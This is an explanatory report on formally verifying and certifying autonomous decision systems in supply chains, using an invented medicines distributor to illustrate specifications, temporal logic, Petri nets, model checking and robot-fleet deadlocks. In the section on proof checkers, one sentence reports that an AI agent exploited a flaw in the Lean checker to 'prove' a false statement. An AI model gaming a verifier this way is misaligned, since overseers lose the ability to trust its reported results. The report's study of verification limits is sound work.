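# Formal verification and certification of autonomous decision systems in supply chains and logistics, and their extension to generative agents

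## What is being decided, and what a guarantee can mean

An autonomous decision system is software or a machine that chooses and carries out operational actions without a person approving each one. Warehouses, carriers and distributors use them to move driverless trucks, coordinate fleets of robots, reorder stock, plan transport and, more recently, respond when a shipment runs late. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program, a model or a single answer satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a product or an organisation meets a standard or a rule. A company can have either one without the other, although people often treat them as the same thing.

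This report uses a broad definition of autonomy. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2019) limits the term to artificially intelligent systems that decide without human interaction. In logistics, we also count a ten-line reorder program as autonomous if nobody approves its orders.

Companies differ in how much decision-making they hand over to software. Eugene Amigud, an executive at the logistics software company Infios, described three settings in an interview with Hamblin (*Graduated Autonomy for Supply Chain AI*). In the assisted setting, the software proposes a new route for a shipment caught in bad weather and a person approves it. In the automated setting, the user fixes a policy, for example that the software may handle any projected delay of up to 48 hours and must report the rest. In the autonomous setting, there is no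 fixed limit, and the software works out from the circumstances when to notify someone. Amigud, who sells this kind of product, presents the progression as a matter of growing trust, but the loss of the fixed limit matters more to whoever has to verify the system. A program can check whether a delay is within 48 hours, and a proof can refer to that limit, but neither is possible for "a delay serious enough to tell someone about" until somebody defines it.

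In medicine supply chains, at least, autonomous decision-making is still mostly an ambition. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a study funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), drew on interviews with people who run biopharmaceutical supply chains. It found that much of the work was still manual, with spreadsheets filling the gaps between systems. Some companies used generative AI to draft meeting minutes, and others were working towards supply chains that detect and correct disruptions with almost no human help.

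### Four kinds of decision system

What anyone can prove about a system depends heavily on how it arrives at its decisions.

A **rule-based program** follows instructions that a person wrote, such as ordering a set quantity when stock falls below a set level. Some fleet software works this way. The *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) describes a product from the robot maker MiR in which a user with basic programming skills sets the priorities and the software then assigns work based on each robot's location and availability.

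An **optimiser** searches for the best answer to a mathematical problem whose objective and constraints a person has written. The same review reports that researchers use integer linear programming (optimisation over whole numbers, with linear constraints) to work out how many robots a warehouse needs. Delivery planning can take a similar form, where the optimiser assigns orders to vans to minimise the total distance without overloading any van.

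With a **learned policy**, training produces the rule for choosing actions and stores it as a large set of numbers that no engineer can read like a program. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, is close to an example. It describes four models trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The models are meant to support fleet coordination, but the paper compares them on prediction, so it is not yet evidence of a learned rule directing a warehouse floor.

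A **generative agent** uses a generative model, usually a large language model, to choose actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as placing an order or changing a booking. Vendors now sell such agents to retail buyers. According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), Pactum, a software company that sells negotiating bots, claims on its website that Walmart has used them to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. The company's claim is not evidence of how often the bots get something wrong.

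Real operations combine different kinds of decision system. An agent may call an optimiser, whose plan then goes to trucks that follow hand-written rules. A guarantee about the trucks gives no information about the agent.

### An invented distributor

The running example is an invented medicines distributor, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. It has 200 driverless trucks that move pallets around its warehouses, each running 6,000 hours a year, for a total of 1.2 million truck-hours. An optimiser plans its deliveries. Some shipments are cold-chain, meaning that the product must stay within a temperature range (often 2–8°C) until it reaches the customer, and these may need rerouting when something goes wrong. Management also proposes to let a generative agent place 1,000 purchase orders a day. If one order in 10,000 were badly wrong, the agent would place a bad order every ten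 days on average.

### Testing, proving, checking and certifying

One cold store at this distributor has room for 10,000 boxes of insulin, and a small rule-based program currently reorders for it. Whenever the boxes in the store plus the boxes on order fall below 4,000, the program orders 5,000 more. The specification is that the store never holds more than 10,000 boxes.

Testing means running the program on chosen cases. If an engineer simulates 1,000 days of sales and sees no overflow, the result covers only those 1,000 days. In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim (2026) explain in terms of logic that each passed test settles one instance, while safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps. A finite list of passed tests proves that claim only if the list is known to cover every case, but a single overflow disproves it.

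Tests can still support a claim about rates. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one may infer a failure rate probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. (They may not: human drivers could become more aggressive around such vehicles once they are used to them.)

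Suppose one of the distributor's trucks runs for a full year, 6,000 hours, without a dangerous failure. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, a truck that fails once every 2,000 hours on average still has a 5% chance of passing that test, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. At that rate the whole fleet would have 600 dangerous failures a year. The distributor would need three million failure-free hours, or two and a half years of running the entire fleet, to rule out anything worse than one failure per million hours with 95% confidence.

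Formal verification instead tries to prove a claim about the cold store, in this case that its *stock position* never exceeds 8,999 boxes. The stock position is the number of boxes in the store plus the number on order, and we assume it starts at 6,000.

- A sale lowers the position.
- A delivery moves boxes from "on order" to "in the store" and leaves the position unchanged.
- The program orders only when the position is at most 3,999, so just after an order it is at most 8,999.

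No step can break the bound, and the store can never hold more than the position, so it never holds more than 10,000. The argument covers every possible sequence of sales and deliveries, however long, without checking each one. A property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the violation is an *invariant*, and Kang and Kim describe it as the usual form of a safety proof. They also explain that a particular program can be proved safe even though Alan Turing's work on undecidability implies that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

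Now suppose that hospitals can return unopened boxes. The position stands at 3,999, the program orders 5,000, a hospital sends back 2,000, the delivery arrives, and the store has 10,999 boxes but room for only 10,000. The proof was correct, but its model included only sales and deliveries, not returns. If returns were added, a model checker (a tool that automatically searches every state a model can reach) would find this sequence or one like it. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software used as a medical device, describes such counterexamples as the real value of the method because they give the engineer the exact inputs that break the system.

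Checking at run time means monitoring the actual operation. The distributor could add a guard, a program that checks each proposed action against rules before it is carried out, and set it to block any order that would take the position above 10,000. Kang and Kim point out that such a monitor blocks only what passes through it. An order that a buyer places by telephone would bypass the guard. The guard also can do little about returns, because the hospital makes them, not the program.

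ISO's *conformity assessment* page defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes many of the standards but certifies nothing itself. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, notes in its vocabulary that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. For the reorder program, a certifier might read the requirements and the test records, ask who may change the code, and look at how the distributor trains its staff. It could issue a certificate on that basis without seeing any mathematical proof.

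Even demanding certification standards can be met without a complete proof that the code is correct. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, have compared their proofs with what certifiers require. Common Criteria, the international standard for computer security, has seven assurance levels and requires formal methods only from the sixth. Even at the seventh, the link between the design and the actual code may be informal. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, only recommends formal verification at its two highest risk levels. According to the developers, testing against a specification written in formal notation satisfies that recommendation. If they are right, "formal verification" in a certification file may refer to such tests. They have an interest in the comparison, since their own proofs go further than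 the standards require.

Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone are not sufficient evidence for certifying autonomous robots. This is a view about what certifiers should require, and certifiers have not settled that question for newer systems. In *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a NASA presentation on aerospace, Morris and Brat (2025) say that traditional systems have an established but expensive path to certification, and that it is unclear whether a path exists for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

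### What a proof rests on

A proof holds relative to a specification and a model. Kang and Kim list four conditions that the proof itself does not establish, but that must hold for an accepted safety proof to guarantee that the deployed system is safe. The proof checker must accept only genuine proofs, the logical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by "safe", and the model must match the deployed system.

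The insulin store fails the last condition once a hospital returns enough boxes. It arguably fails the condition on definitions too, because the distributor doesn't want a permanently empty store, but no one wrote that into the specification, so an empty store satisfies it.

Of the four, the assumptions seem to deserve the most worry. The proof of the seL4 kernel assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises readers to worry about assumptions like these rather than about the proof checker. *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* (2017) offers some independent support, citing a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found critical bugs in several verified distributed systems. A common cause was a mismatch between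 what the proofs assumed and how the network, libraries and operating system behaved.

Proof checkers sometimes fail. Kang and Kim report that recent releases of Lean, a widely used checker, fixed several flaws in its core, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to "prove" a false statement. The seL4 developers rely on a different checker, and independent re-checking reduces the risk. In logistics, the match between model and operation seems a much weaker point than the checker, because customs offices, weather and other companies' lorries are harder to model than the processor and memory that surround a kernel.

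### What the guarantee is about

A claim of "guaranteed safe" must also specify what is safe. Suppose the distributor sends vaccines to a hospital on a planned 48-hour journey, in packaging that keeps them at 2–8°C for 96 hours.

A guarantee may cover a *component*, for example that a temperature sensor is accurate to within half a degree, or that a warehouse truck stops when its scanner detects a person. Such claims are narrow, and engineers can often test them well or prove them.

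A guarantee may cover a *single decision*. Suppose the distributor sets a rule that no reroute may add more than 24 hours, and a guard always enforces it. Bad weather, a strike and a missed connection then lead to three reroutes, each adding 20 hours. All three pass the check, but the vaccines are now due to arrive after 108 hours in packaging that protects them for only 96.

So the distributor checks the whole plan instead of each decision separately, and requires that the planned total never exceed 96 hours. Two reroutes pass, with a total of 88 hours, but a third would exceed the limit. The same problem arises with a purchasing agent, whose thousand daily orders may each stay within a spending limit but together empty the account.

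The hospital cares about an *outcome in the world*, namely that no patient receives a spoiled vaccine. If a lorry with an approved 88-hour plan waits 12 hours at a border, the vaccines are ruined even though the sensor, the reroutes and the plan all met their specifications.

A guarantee about outcomes therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of the operation from which one can work out what an action may lead to. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier shows that an AI system satisfies a safety specification relative to such a model. The model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, conservatively where possible. The result may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than an outright proof of safety, and a bound seems the realistic hope for any operation involving borders. ARIA is funding work towards such guarantees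 for supply chains, including a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only when it has a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper is a position paper, which argues that such world models are feasible but does not demonstrate it.

### The order of work

Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system containing an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than looking for a proof afterwards. This determines most of the order of work: specify, model, prove, check at run time, argue, certify.

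For the insulin store, one person first specifies that it must never overflow and, this time, that it must never run out. Another models sales, deliveries and returns. If hospitals never send back more than 1,000 boxes between one order and the next, the earlier proof still holds with a new bound of 9,999. Showing that the store never runs out takes a separate proof, with some assumption about how fast boxes sell and how late deliveries can be. A run-time check counts the returns and raises an alarm when they are close to exceeding 1,000, because the proof no longer applies beyond that limit. The distributor then assembles an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It includes the proof, the test records and the hospitals' contracts. A certifier reads the case and asks what happens if a recall sends back 3,000 boxes in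 a day, so the specification has to be revisited.

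## Writing down what must never happen

Every dispatcher at the medicines distributor knows not to hand over a cold-chain batch that has been too warm until the quality team has looked at it. People can follow this rule because they can ask a colleague what it means, but it is too vague to prove anything from. It doesn't say how warm is too warm, whether "hand over" means reaching the hospital or getting a signature, or whether a glance at the temperature log counts as looking.

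To turn the rule into a specification, somebody has to settle each of those questions in terms of things the distributor can observe. ARIA's report on self-healing supply chains likewise ties a safety specification to observable states of the world. Suppose the distributor chooses these definitions:

- An *excursion* is a temperature reading outside 2–8°C.
- *Delivered* means that the hospital has signed for the batch.
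- *Cleared* means that the batch has had no excursion, or that a quality assessor has released it since the latest one.

The rule is now that no batch may ever be delivered unless it has been cleared. This doesn't fully capture what the hospital cares about, which is whether the vaccine still works. Nobody can observe that during transport, so the temperature history has to stand in for it.

### What to minimise and what to forbid

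Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, the software company that leads ARIA's supply chain work. In the ARIA SgAI Notebook, the working notes of the Safeguarded AI programme, he describes a late vaccine shipment whose container is warming towards the temperature limit. The controller can continue the journey, pause it in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock. It should minimise expected waste, delay, cost and the risk of a stock-out. Separately, there are things it must never do, such as deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment.

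A prohibition removes an action from the options before the optimiser compares costs. If the action instead carries a large penalty within a single score, the optimiser will still choose it when the alternative costs more. Suppose the distributor sets a penalty of £50,000 for delivering an unassessed batch, and missing the delivery would cost £60,000. The optimiser then delivers the batch because doing so costs £10,000 less. Raising the penalty works only until missing a more valuable delivery would cost more than the new amount.

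ARIA's report is less strict about this and lists lower cost and less waste as part of a safety specification. The Notebook's separation seems more useful, since a verifier can't check "reduce waste" until somebody sets a threshold.

Every route carries some chance of an excursion, so a rule against any risk would exclude every route. The distributor must instead choose a small upper limit on the probability of an excursion, which the Notebook writes as ε.

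ARIA's report gives four safety criteria for a system that manages temperature in transit. The system must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature excursion. It must never allow delivery of a product that has failed or needs assessment after an excursion. It must always correctly detect and respond to excursions. When it redirects products, it must respect overall business and patient needs, for example by not taking stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower-priority one.

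The ban on delivery can almost be written as a formula, but the ban on increasing risk first needs a baseline to compare the risk with. If the baseline is the risk of carrying on as planned, the system is not allowed to raise a shipment's risk from 0.10% to 0.11%, even to stop a hospital from running out. A fixed upper limit on risk would probably serve patients better.

### Three requirements in temporal logic

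Temporal logic is a notation for claims about how a system behaves over time. A formula is true or false of a *run*, which is one possible sequence of states, and a system satisfies the formula if every possible run does. The delivery rule looks like this:

□ ¬(delivered ∧ ¬cleared)

The box □ means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula therefore means that the batch is at no time both delivered and uncleared. Many operational rules have a similar form. *Petri Net-Powered Agents* (Ma, 2026) gives the example that human approval always comes before certain actions.

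A system that never delivers anything satisfies that formula, so the distributor also needs to say what must happen. One such requirement is that every batch awaiting assessment always eventually gets a decision:

□ (awaiting → ◇ (cleared ∨ rejected))

The arrow → means "if … then", the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and ∨ means "or". This formula sets no deadline, so a decision two years after the vaccine expires would satisfy it. Writing ◇≤24 in place of ◇ requires the decision within 24 hours. The deadline also lets us check the requirement against a log, because any batch still waiting after 24 hours violates it. Without a deadline, a log could never prove a violation, since the decision might still come after the log ends.

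For the risk of an excursion, the distributor can set a limit on probability:

P≤0.001 [ ◇≤96 excursion ]

This means that the probability of an excursion within 96 hours of dispatch is at most one in 1,000. The limit applies to each shipment, though a manager who hears "one in a thousand" may well assume it covers the whole year. If 1,000 shipments each carry exactly that risk independently, the chance of at least one excursion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Programs such as PRISM can check formulas of this kind against a probabilistic model. One of PRISM's creators, David Parker, works with HASH on supply chains, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025).

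### A world model made of circles and boxes

A formula is true or false of a model of the operation, and HASH and ARIA use *Petri nets* as their models. A Petri net has *places*, drawn as circles, which stand for conditions or stocks of something, and *transitions*, drawn as boxes, which stand for events. *Tokens* sit in the places and show what currently holds. A transition can fire only when each of its input places has a token. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. A *marking* is the arrangement of tokens at a given moment, and it is *reachable* if some sequence of firings leads to it from the start.

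In this net for one batch, one token shows where the batch is and another shows the status of its temperature log. The first token starts in Depot, and the second starts in Cleared because the batch has had no excursion.

| Transition | Removes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| dispatch | Depot | In transit |
| excursion | In transit, Cleared | In transit, Awaiting |
| clear | Awaiting | Cleared |
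| reject | Awaiting | Rejected |
| send back | In transit, Rejected | Returned, Rejected |
| deliver | In transit | Delivered |

The last row looks harmless, since a driver can only deliver what is on the lorry. But three firings lead to the marking that the distributor wants to forbid:

1. *Dispatch* fires. The tokens are in In transit and Cleared.
2. *Excursion* fires. The tokens are in In transit and Awaiting.
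3. *Deliver* fires, since it needs only the token in In transit. The tokens are in Delivered and Awaiting.

The hospital now has a batch whose temperature log nobody has assessed. The driver broke no rule in the model, because none links delivery to the log. If an assessor then rejects the log, the hospital has a failed batch.

The repair is to make *deliver* require a cleared batch. It now removes tokens from In transit and Cleared, and puts tokens in Delivered and Cleared. There are four places for the batch and three for the log, which makes twelve conceivable combinations. The original net could reach eight of them. The repaired net can reach six:

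- Depot and Cleared
- In transit and Cleared
- In transit and Awaiting
- In transit and Rejected
- Returned and Rejected
- Delivered and Cleared

The list includes neither Delivered with Awaiting nor Delivered with Rejected. Checking every transition from each of the six states confirms that none leads outside the list.

A short argument gives the same result without the list. Every transition that removes a token from one of the log places puts one back in one of them, so Cleared, Awaiting and Rejected always hold exactly one token between them. The same is true of the four places for the batch, and both facts are invariants. *Deliver* requires a token in Cleared, so Awaiting and Rejected are empty when it occurs. They stay empty after delivery because only *excursion* can start a new assessment, and it requires a batch in transit. Software can find such invariants automatically. TINA, a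 toolbox from the French laboratory LAAS, has a component that does this, according to LAAS's *About Tina*.

The repaired net also guarantees a decision on every log awaiting assessment, but only if we assume that the net never stops while a transition can still fire. A plain Petri net doesn't require this, so without the assumption an assessor might never assess a waiting log.

### Adding batch numbers, clocks and temperatures

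The proof covers one batch. It fails if two batches go through the same net, starting with two tokens in Depot and two in Cleared. If both are dispatched and one has an excursion, there are two tokens in In transit, one in Cleared and one in Awaiting. *Deliver* fires for the good batch and puts the token back in Cleared. It can then fire again with the same token, and the hospital receives the batch awaiting assessment.

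The cause is that plain tokens are all alike, so one batch's clearance works for another. *Coloured* Petri nets solve this by letting tokens carry data, such as a batch number, a product and an expiry date, and letting transitions have conditions on that data. *Deliver* can then require that the batch and the clearance have the same number. It could also require enough remaining shelf life. (Petri net authors call such a condition a guard, a different thing from the run-time guard that blocks an order.)

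Plain nets also don't represent time. A September 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook illustrates this with a supplier that delivers liquid nitrogen to two customers' tanks using one tanker. One customer reorders when its tank falls to 16 units, which last roughly 17 hours at about 0.96 units an hour. But the tanker may have just left for the other customer. Delivery could then take 19 hours: nine to reach the other customer, four to return and six to reach the customer who is running out. A plain net can show that the tank might run dry, but the 17 and 19 hours come from a *timed* net, in which transitions take time. In a *stochastic* net, each transition that can fire draws a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay fires first. This makes it possible to estimate how often the tank runs dry.

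The fullest version that HASH and ARIA use is the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net. The data on a token can change continuously while the token sits in a place, with or without random noise. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed this type of net at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to observe in tests. For a cold-chain batch, the changing data would be its temperature, time outside the range and remaining shelf life.

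Suppose a container's refrigeration fails with the batch at 5°C and the outside air at 25°C. If the batch warms in proportion to the difference, its temperature θ follows

dθ/dt = 0.02 × (25 − θ)

with time in hours and a warming constant that we have invented. It warms by 0.4°C in the first hour or so, then slightly more slowly, and reaches 8°C after 50 × ln(20/17) ≈ 8.1 hours. The nearest cold store is six hours away on average. What is the chance of getting there too late?

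The chance depends on how the model draws journey times. With an exponential distribution, a common choice for stochastic nets, it is about 26%. The Notebook warns that this distribution lets a lorry arrive almost at once or take far longer than the average, and its fullest model uses a lognormal distribution, which has a more realistic spread. If 95% of journeys take between 4.5 and 8 hours, a lognormal distribution centred on six hours gives a chance of about 2%. Both figures break the limit of one in 1,000, so the controller should look for another option. But the gap between them comes entirely from the choice of distribution, and a proof relative to either model would be valid.

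The richer nets are also harder to verify. Temperature can take infinitely many values, so a tool can't list every marking as we did above. It has to group markings together, calculate a bound or run simulations. About 3,000 simulated shipments without an excursion would support, with 95% confidence, an excursion rate of at most one in 1,000, but only for shipments that behave like the simulated ones.

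HASH has built Petrinaut, an open-source, browser-based tool for drawing and running these nets (Vilkinsons, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Its AI assistant drafts a net from a plain description. According to HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026), the assistant first asks about the key states, the events between them and what the user wants to measure, then writes the net and corrects any code that fails to compile. The user can then change the assumptions and run many simulations.

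Petrinaut looks like a sensible way to get a first model from someone who has never seen a Petri net. But code that compiles may still describe the wrong warehouse, and running many simulations tests a model without proving its properties. HASH also claims on its *Simulations* page that its Petri net engine supports rigorous verification of several properties, including reachability and freedom from deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. This is the vendor's own description, and the page gives no worked proof for a real supply chain.

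### What the SAILS interviewers found

The distributor's net was easy to write because we invented the distributor. Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chains (SAILS), a project that HASH runs with the University of Oxford, tried to find out how real companies make these decisions. In 2025, the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. ARIA published the results in the report that contains the four safety criteria.

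Much of what a specification would need was in people's heads. Planners often weighed options without writing them down and negotiated them informally, and company systems rarely recorded how they had judged a risk or when they thought a rule could be relaxed. Planners also routinely corrected their software by hand, for instance when its forecasts were always off in a certain market or nobody had yet entered an upcoming tariff. A specification copied from the official procedure would omit these judgments and corrections. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with two of the company's executives, Vilkinsons says that a process that looks like ten steps may really contain 50, with 20 branches. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that people can take a while to discover that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

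Data was the most consistent barrier. Some factory machines store their data locally, and data quality and completeness remained a concern even at companies with suitable systems. This mostly hurts the world model. The distributor can't estimate how often a journey takes more than eight hours if nobody recorded arrival times. Companies can also use process mining to derive Petri nets from event logs, but Khodadadi, Zare and colleagues (2025) report that existing tools often don't support conditions on transitions, such as the one our repair needed once there were two batches.

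The interviewers also found that suppliers and other partners may be unable or unwilling to share data because of contracts, immature technology or commercial interest. If a carrier won't share its records, the middle part of the net is missing. The distributor can model that part from the contract, which might promise that the carrier hands over every batch within 12 hours, and treat the promise as an assumption to monitor. Computer scientists have long modelled business exchanges in a similar way. *Model Checking Contractual Protocols* represents each party's view of a contract as a separate Petri net, then combines the nets and checks the result.

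HASH, which wrote the SAILS report, sells software for organising this kind of knowledge, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The report also doesn't include how many interviewees raised each problem. Still, the finding that experts know unwritten rules is unsurprising, and a specification based only on documents would probably miss those rules.

### Why nobody can prove that software detects every excursion

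One of the four criteria requires the system to "always correctly detect and respond to temperature excursions". The distributor defined an excursion as a *reading* outside 2–8°C. Under that definition, a program that checks every reading detects every excursion. This would be easy to prove, but the proof would be nearly worthless because the vaccine can get warm and spoil while the sensor still reads within range.

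If an excursion instead means that the *product* leaves the range, no proof about the software is enough, because the software can receive the same readings whether or not the product is in range. The sensor may have a flat battery, or sit next to the coolant while a box in the far corner warms up.

The distributor can prove only a conditional claim. Suppose that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5°C, that it sends a reading every 15 minutes, that the product warms by at most 0.4°C an hour and that the sensor is where the product is warmest. When the product passes 8°C, the latest reading is at most 15 minutes old. The product was then at 7.9°C or more, so the reading was at least 7.4°C. A program that raises the alarm when a reading reaches 7.4°C therefore catches every case of overheating, and a similar margin works for the lower temperature limit. The margin also causes false alarms,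 since a batch at an acceptable 7°C may show as 7.5°C.

Each of those assumptions needs its own evidence, such as calibration certificates, tests of where the container warms fastest and records of sensor failures. The distributor also needs a rule for missing readings, such as treating 20 minutes without a reading as an excursion and sending the log for assessment. The "always detect" requirement then becomes a proof about the program and a bound on how often sensors fail in ways the program can't notice. A second sensor helps less if both came from the same faulty production run.

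### Finding out that the specification is wrong

A specification that is too loose may go unnoticed for years, while one that is too strict is usually noticed quickly because it blocks something sensible and somebody complains.

Searching for counterexamples finds some of these errors. For example, a model checker would show that the repaired net violates the seemingly obvious requirement that every batch in transit is eventually delivered or returned. The counterexample is a loop in which a batch has an excursion, an assessor clears it, and the same two steps repeat for ever. Although no lorry drives for ever, the loop exposes a real gap in the specification, which allows delivery after any number of excursions as long as somebody cleared each one. Ten separate hours at 9°C may spoil a vaccine even if each hour would be harmless on its own. The distributor therefore needs a limit on total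 exposure, and each batch's token has to carry the running total.

Counterexamples can also point to a repair in the operation. *Modelling and Analysis of Supply Chains using Product Time Petri Nets* (Lubat, Hladik and colleagues, 2026) models a factory, its suppliers and the managers who approve parts, with a limit of 210 days for the whole process. With two suppliers and one manager, the model got stuck because both suppliers needed the manager at once. When the factory instead placed one of its orders 50 to 100 days after the start, one manager was enough, as long as approving a change took no more than 60 days. When approval could take up to 175 days, the later order made the whole chain miss its deadline. The times are typical values informed by one author's work as a supply chain engineer, not records from a real factory. The study stopped at four suppliers because the number of states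 grew so fast.

The paper also shows how easily a formula can say something other than what was intended. Its formula was meant to check whether a deadlock or a timeout occurs. If the minus sign in the printed version stands for "not", the formula means "there is no deadlock at the start, or a timeout eventually occurs". Any model that can make a first move satisfies that, even if it gets stuck later. (The paper also checks that every run ends in success, which would catch the failures anyway.) A simple precaution is to break the model on purpose. If the distributor puts the old *deliver* transition back and the checker still finds no violation, the formula is wrong.

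Replaying past incidents can test the specification against events the modeller didn't think to include. The distributor could run last year's excursions through the specification and compare each result with what its quality staff eventually decided. If the specification would have released a batch that staff later recalled, or blocked one that they released, it has a gap. Replay covers only incidents that happened and were recorded, and the SAILS interviewers found that records of past decisions and the reasons for them were sparse.

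It takes someone who knows the subject to notice some mistakes in a model. The ARIA SgAI Notebook illustrates continuous change with food that loses freshness at a rate of k·e^(−T/20), where T is the storage temperature and k is a constant. It states that warmth speeds up the loss, but in the formula warmth slows it. At 25°C, food would lose freshness at only 37% of the rate at 5°C, so a controller that relied on this model would learn to keep food warm. The code would compile and a proof relative to the model could be flawless, but anyone who knows that food spoils faster in the warm would see the error in the first simulation.

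Reviewers need to read requirements as literally as a verifier does. ARIA's report lists two key requirements for long-range capacity planning. The first is that there should be no significant shortfall in meeting demand. The second reads, "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." It is obviously meant to rule out such investment, and most readers will supply the missing "not" without noticing. A verifier that applied the sentence as written would reject every plan that didn't include significant investment in unneeded supply.

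## Proving that a robot fleet cannot collide or lock up

Two of the distributor's driverless trucks need to go through the same one-lane aisle in opposite directions. The aisle has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and a yard at each end with room for both trucks. Truck A starts in the left yard and truck B starts in the right yard. Both follow a single rule, which is to move forward one place whenever the next place is a free cell or a yard.

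The rule looks safe because no truck ever drives into an occupied cell. This aisle is small enough that we can do a model checker's search by hand.

### Searching the aisle

A *state* records everything the model keeps track of, which here is the position of each truck. Each truck can be in five places, so there are 25 conceivable states. A *move* leads from one state to another, here by moving one truck forward one place. We want the trucks never to be in the same cell of the aisle and never to reach a deadlock, which here means that neither can move and at least one hasn't arrived.

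The search starts with a list that contains only the initial state. It takes a state from the list, checks the properties, works out every possible move and adds any new states that result. From the start, either A enters cell 1 or B enters cell 3, so the search adds two states. It ends when no unexamined states remain.

It finds 19 states. The missing six are the three collisions and three states in which the trucks have somehow swapped places inside the aisle. The rule therefore prevents collisions in this model, whatever the order of the moves. But two of the 19 states are deadlocks, and the search can list the moves that lead to one of them:

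1. A enters cell 1.
2. B enters cell 3.
3. A moves to cell 2.

A now waits for cell 3 and B waits for cell 2, for ever. This list is the counterexample.

One repair is to make each truck reserve the whole aisle before entering and release it on reaching the far yard. The search now finds 16 states, because the three with both trucks in the aisle can no longer be reached. In every state except the last, at least one truck can move. Every move brings a truck closer to its destination, so every run ends after eight moves with both trucks in the right yard. Reserving one cell at a time would not have helped, because the original rule already amounts to that.

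The repair reduces capacity, because a second truck going the same way also has to wait. It also doesn't necessarily work in a larger warehouse. With two aisles, each of two trucks can hold one aisle while waiting for the other, so neither can move.

The model also assumes that a truck looks and moves in a single step, whereas real trucks look first and then move. Under the original rule, truck A in cell 1 and truck B in cell 3 can both look at cell 2, find it free and drive into it. If we split each move into "look" and "go", the search finds this collision.

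### Why the search runs out of room

Two trucks on 100 cells have 9,900 possible placements. Ten distinguishable trucks have 100 × 99 × … × 91, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a billion placements a second would need about 2,000 years to check them all. If each truck can also face in four directions, the number is about a million times larger. This growth is called *state explosion*, and it makes checking every case impractical for the distributor's 200 trucks.

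*Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking* (Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, 2018) models an industrial prototype that carries rocks between a stone pile and a crusher without a driver. The model consists of 12 timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and was checked with a tool called UPPAAL. With only a fixed obstacle on the map, the checker explored 14,191 states in 1.1 seconds to show that the loader always reaches the crusher. One moving obstacle raised this to 227,646 states and 14 seconds. The largest check, that the loader completes a round trip by its deadline, took 590,326 states and 37 seconds. The checks were quick, but the model had only one vehicle on a small grid.

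The choice of tool also matters. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet used five model checkers to verify the decision rules of a drone that inspects pylons. The rules had 221,184 combinations of inputs. Without assumptions to restrict the model, any combination could follow any other, which allowed about 49 billion possible steps. ProB, SPIN and TLC, which store states one by one, failed to verify any of the four required properties within 20 minutes. NuSMV verified each in under a second because it represents large sets of states with compact formulas. Alloy took one to four seconds, but it searched only for violations within 50 steps, so it could have missed longer counterexamples. Dinh and Holvoet warn against generalising from these results, which come from one drone and one set of models.

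### What the remedies give up

Abstraction means leaving details out of the model. If the ten trucks all follow the same rule and we stop telling them apart, the number of placements falls to about 1.7 × 10¹³, which the same computer could check in under five hours. We could still prove that no two trucks collide, but not that truck 7 reaches its bay.

An abstract model is safe for proving that something never happens if it includes everything the real operation can do. Extra behaviour in the model only causes false alarms, but missing behaviour can hide a crash. In the loader study, all the listed checks passed when the moving obstacle followed a preset path. When Gu and colleagues let it move anywhere, the checker found a collision. It also found a *livelock*, in which the loader and the obstacle moved back and forth along the same line and the loader never reached its destination. A person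 walking through a quarry or warehouse is more like the obstacle that can move anywhere than the one on a preset path.

Discretisation replaces continuous quantities with steps, so the model omits anything that happens between two steps. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, derived a limit on the size of these steps. Their robots are 0.4 metres square and move between cells 0.255 metres wide. The longest move, along a diagonal, is 0.36 metres, so a robot's successive positions always overlap. With half-metre cells, the diagonal move would be 0.71 metres, and a robot could hit another's corner between steps without the model registering it. Smaller cells are more accurate but take more computation to check, because halving their width gives four times as many cells and, for five robots, about 1,000 times as many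 placements.

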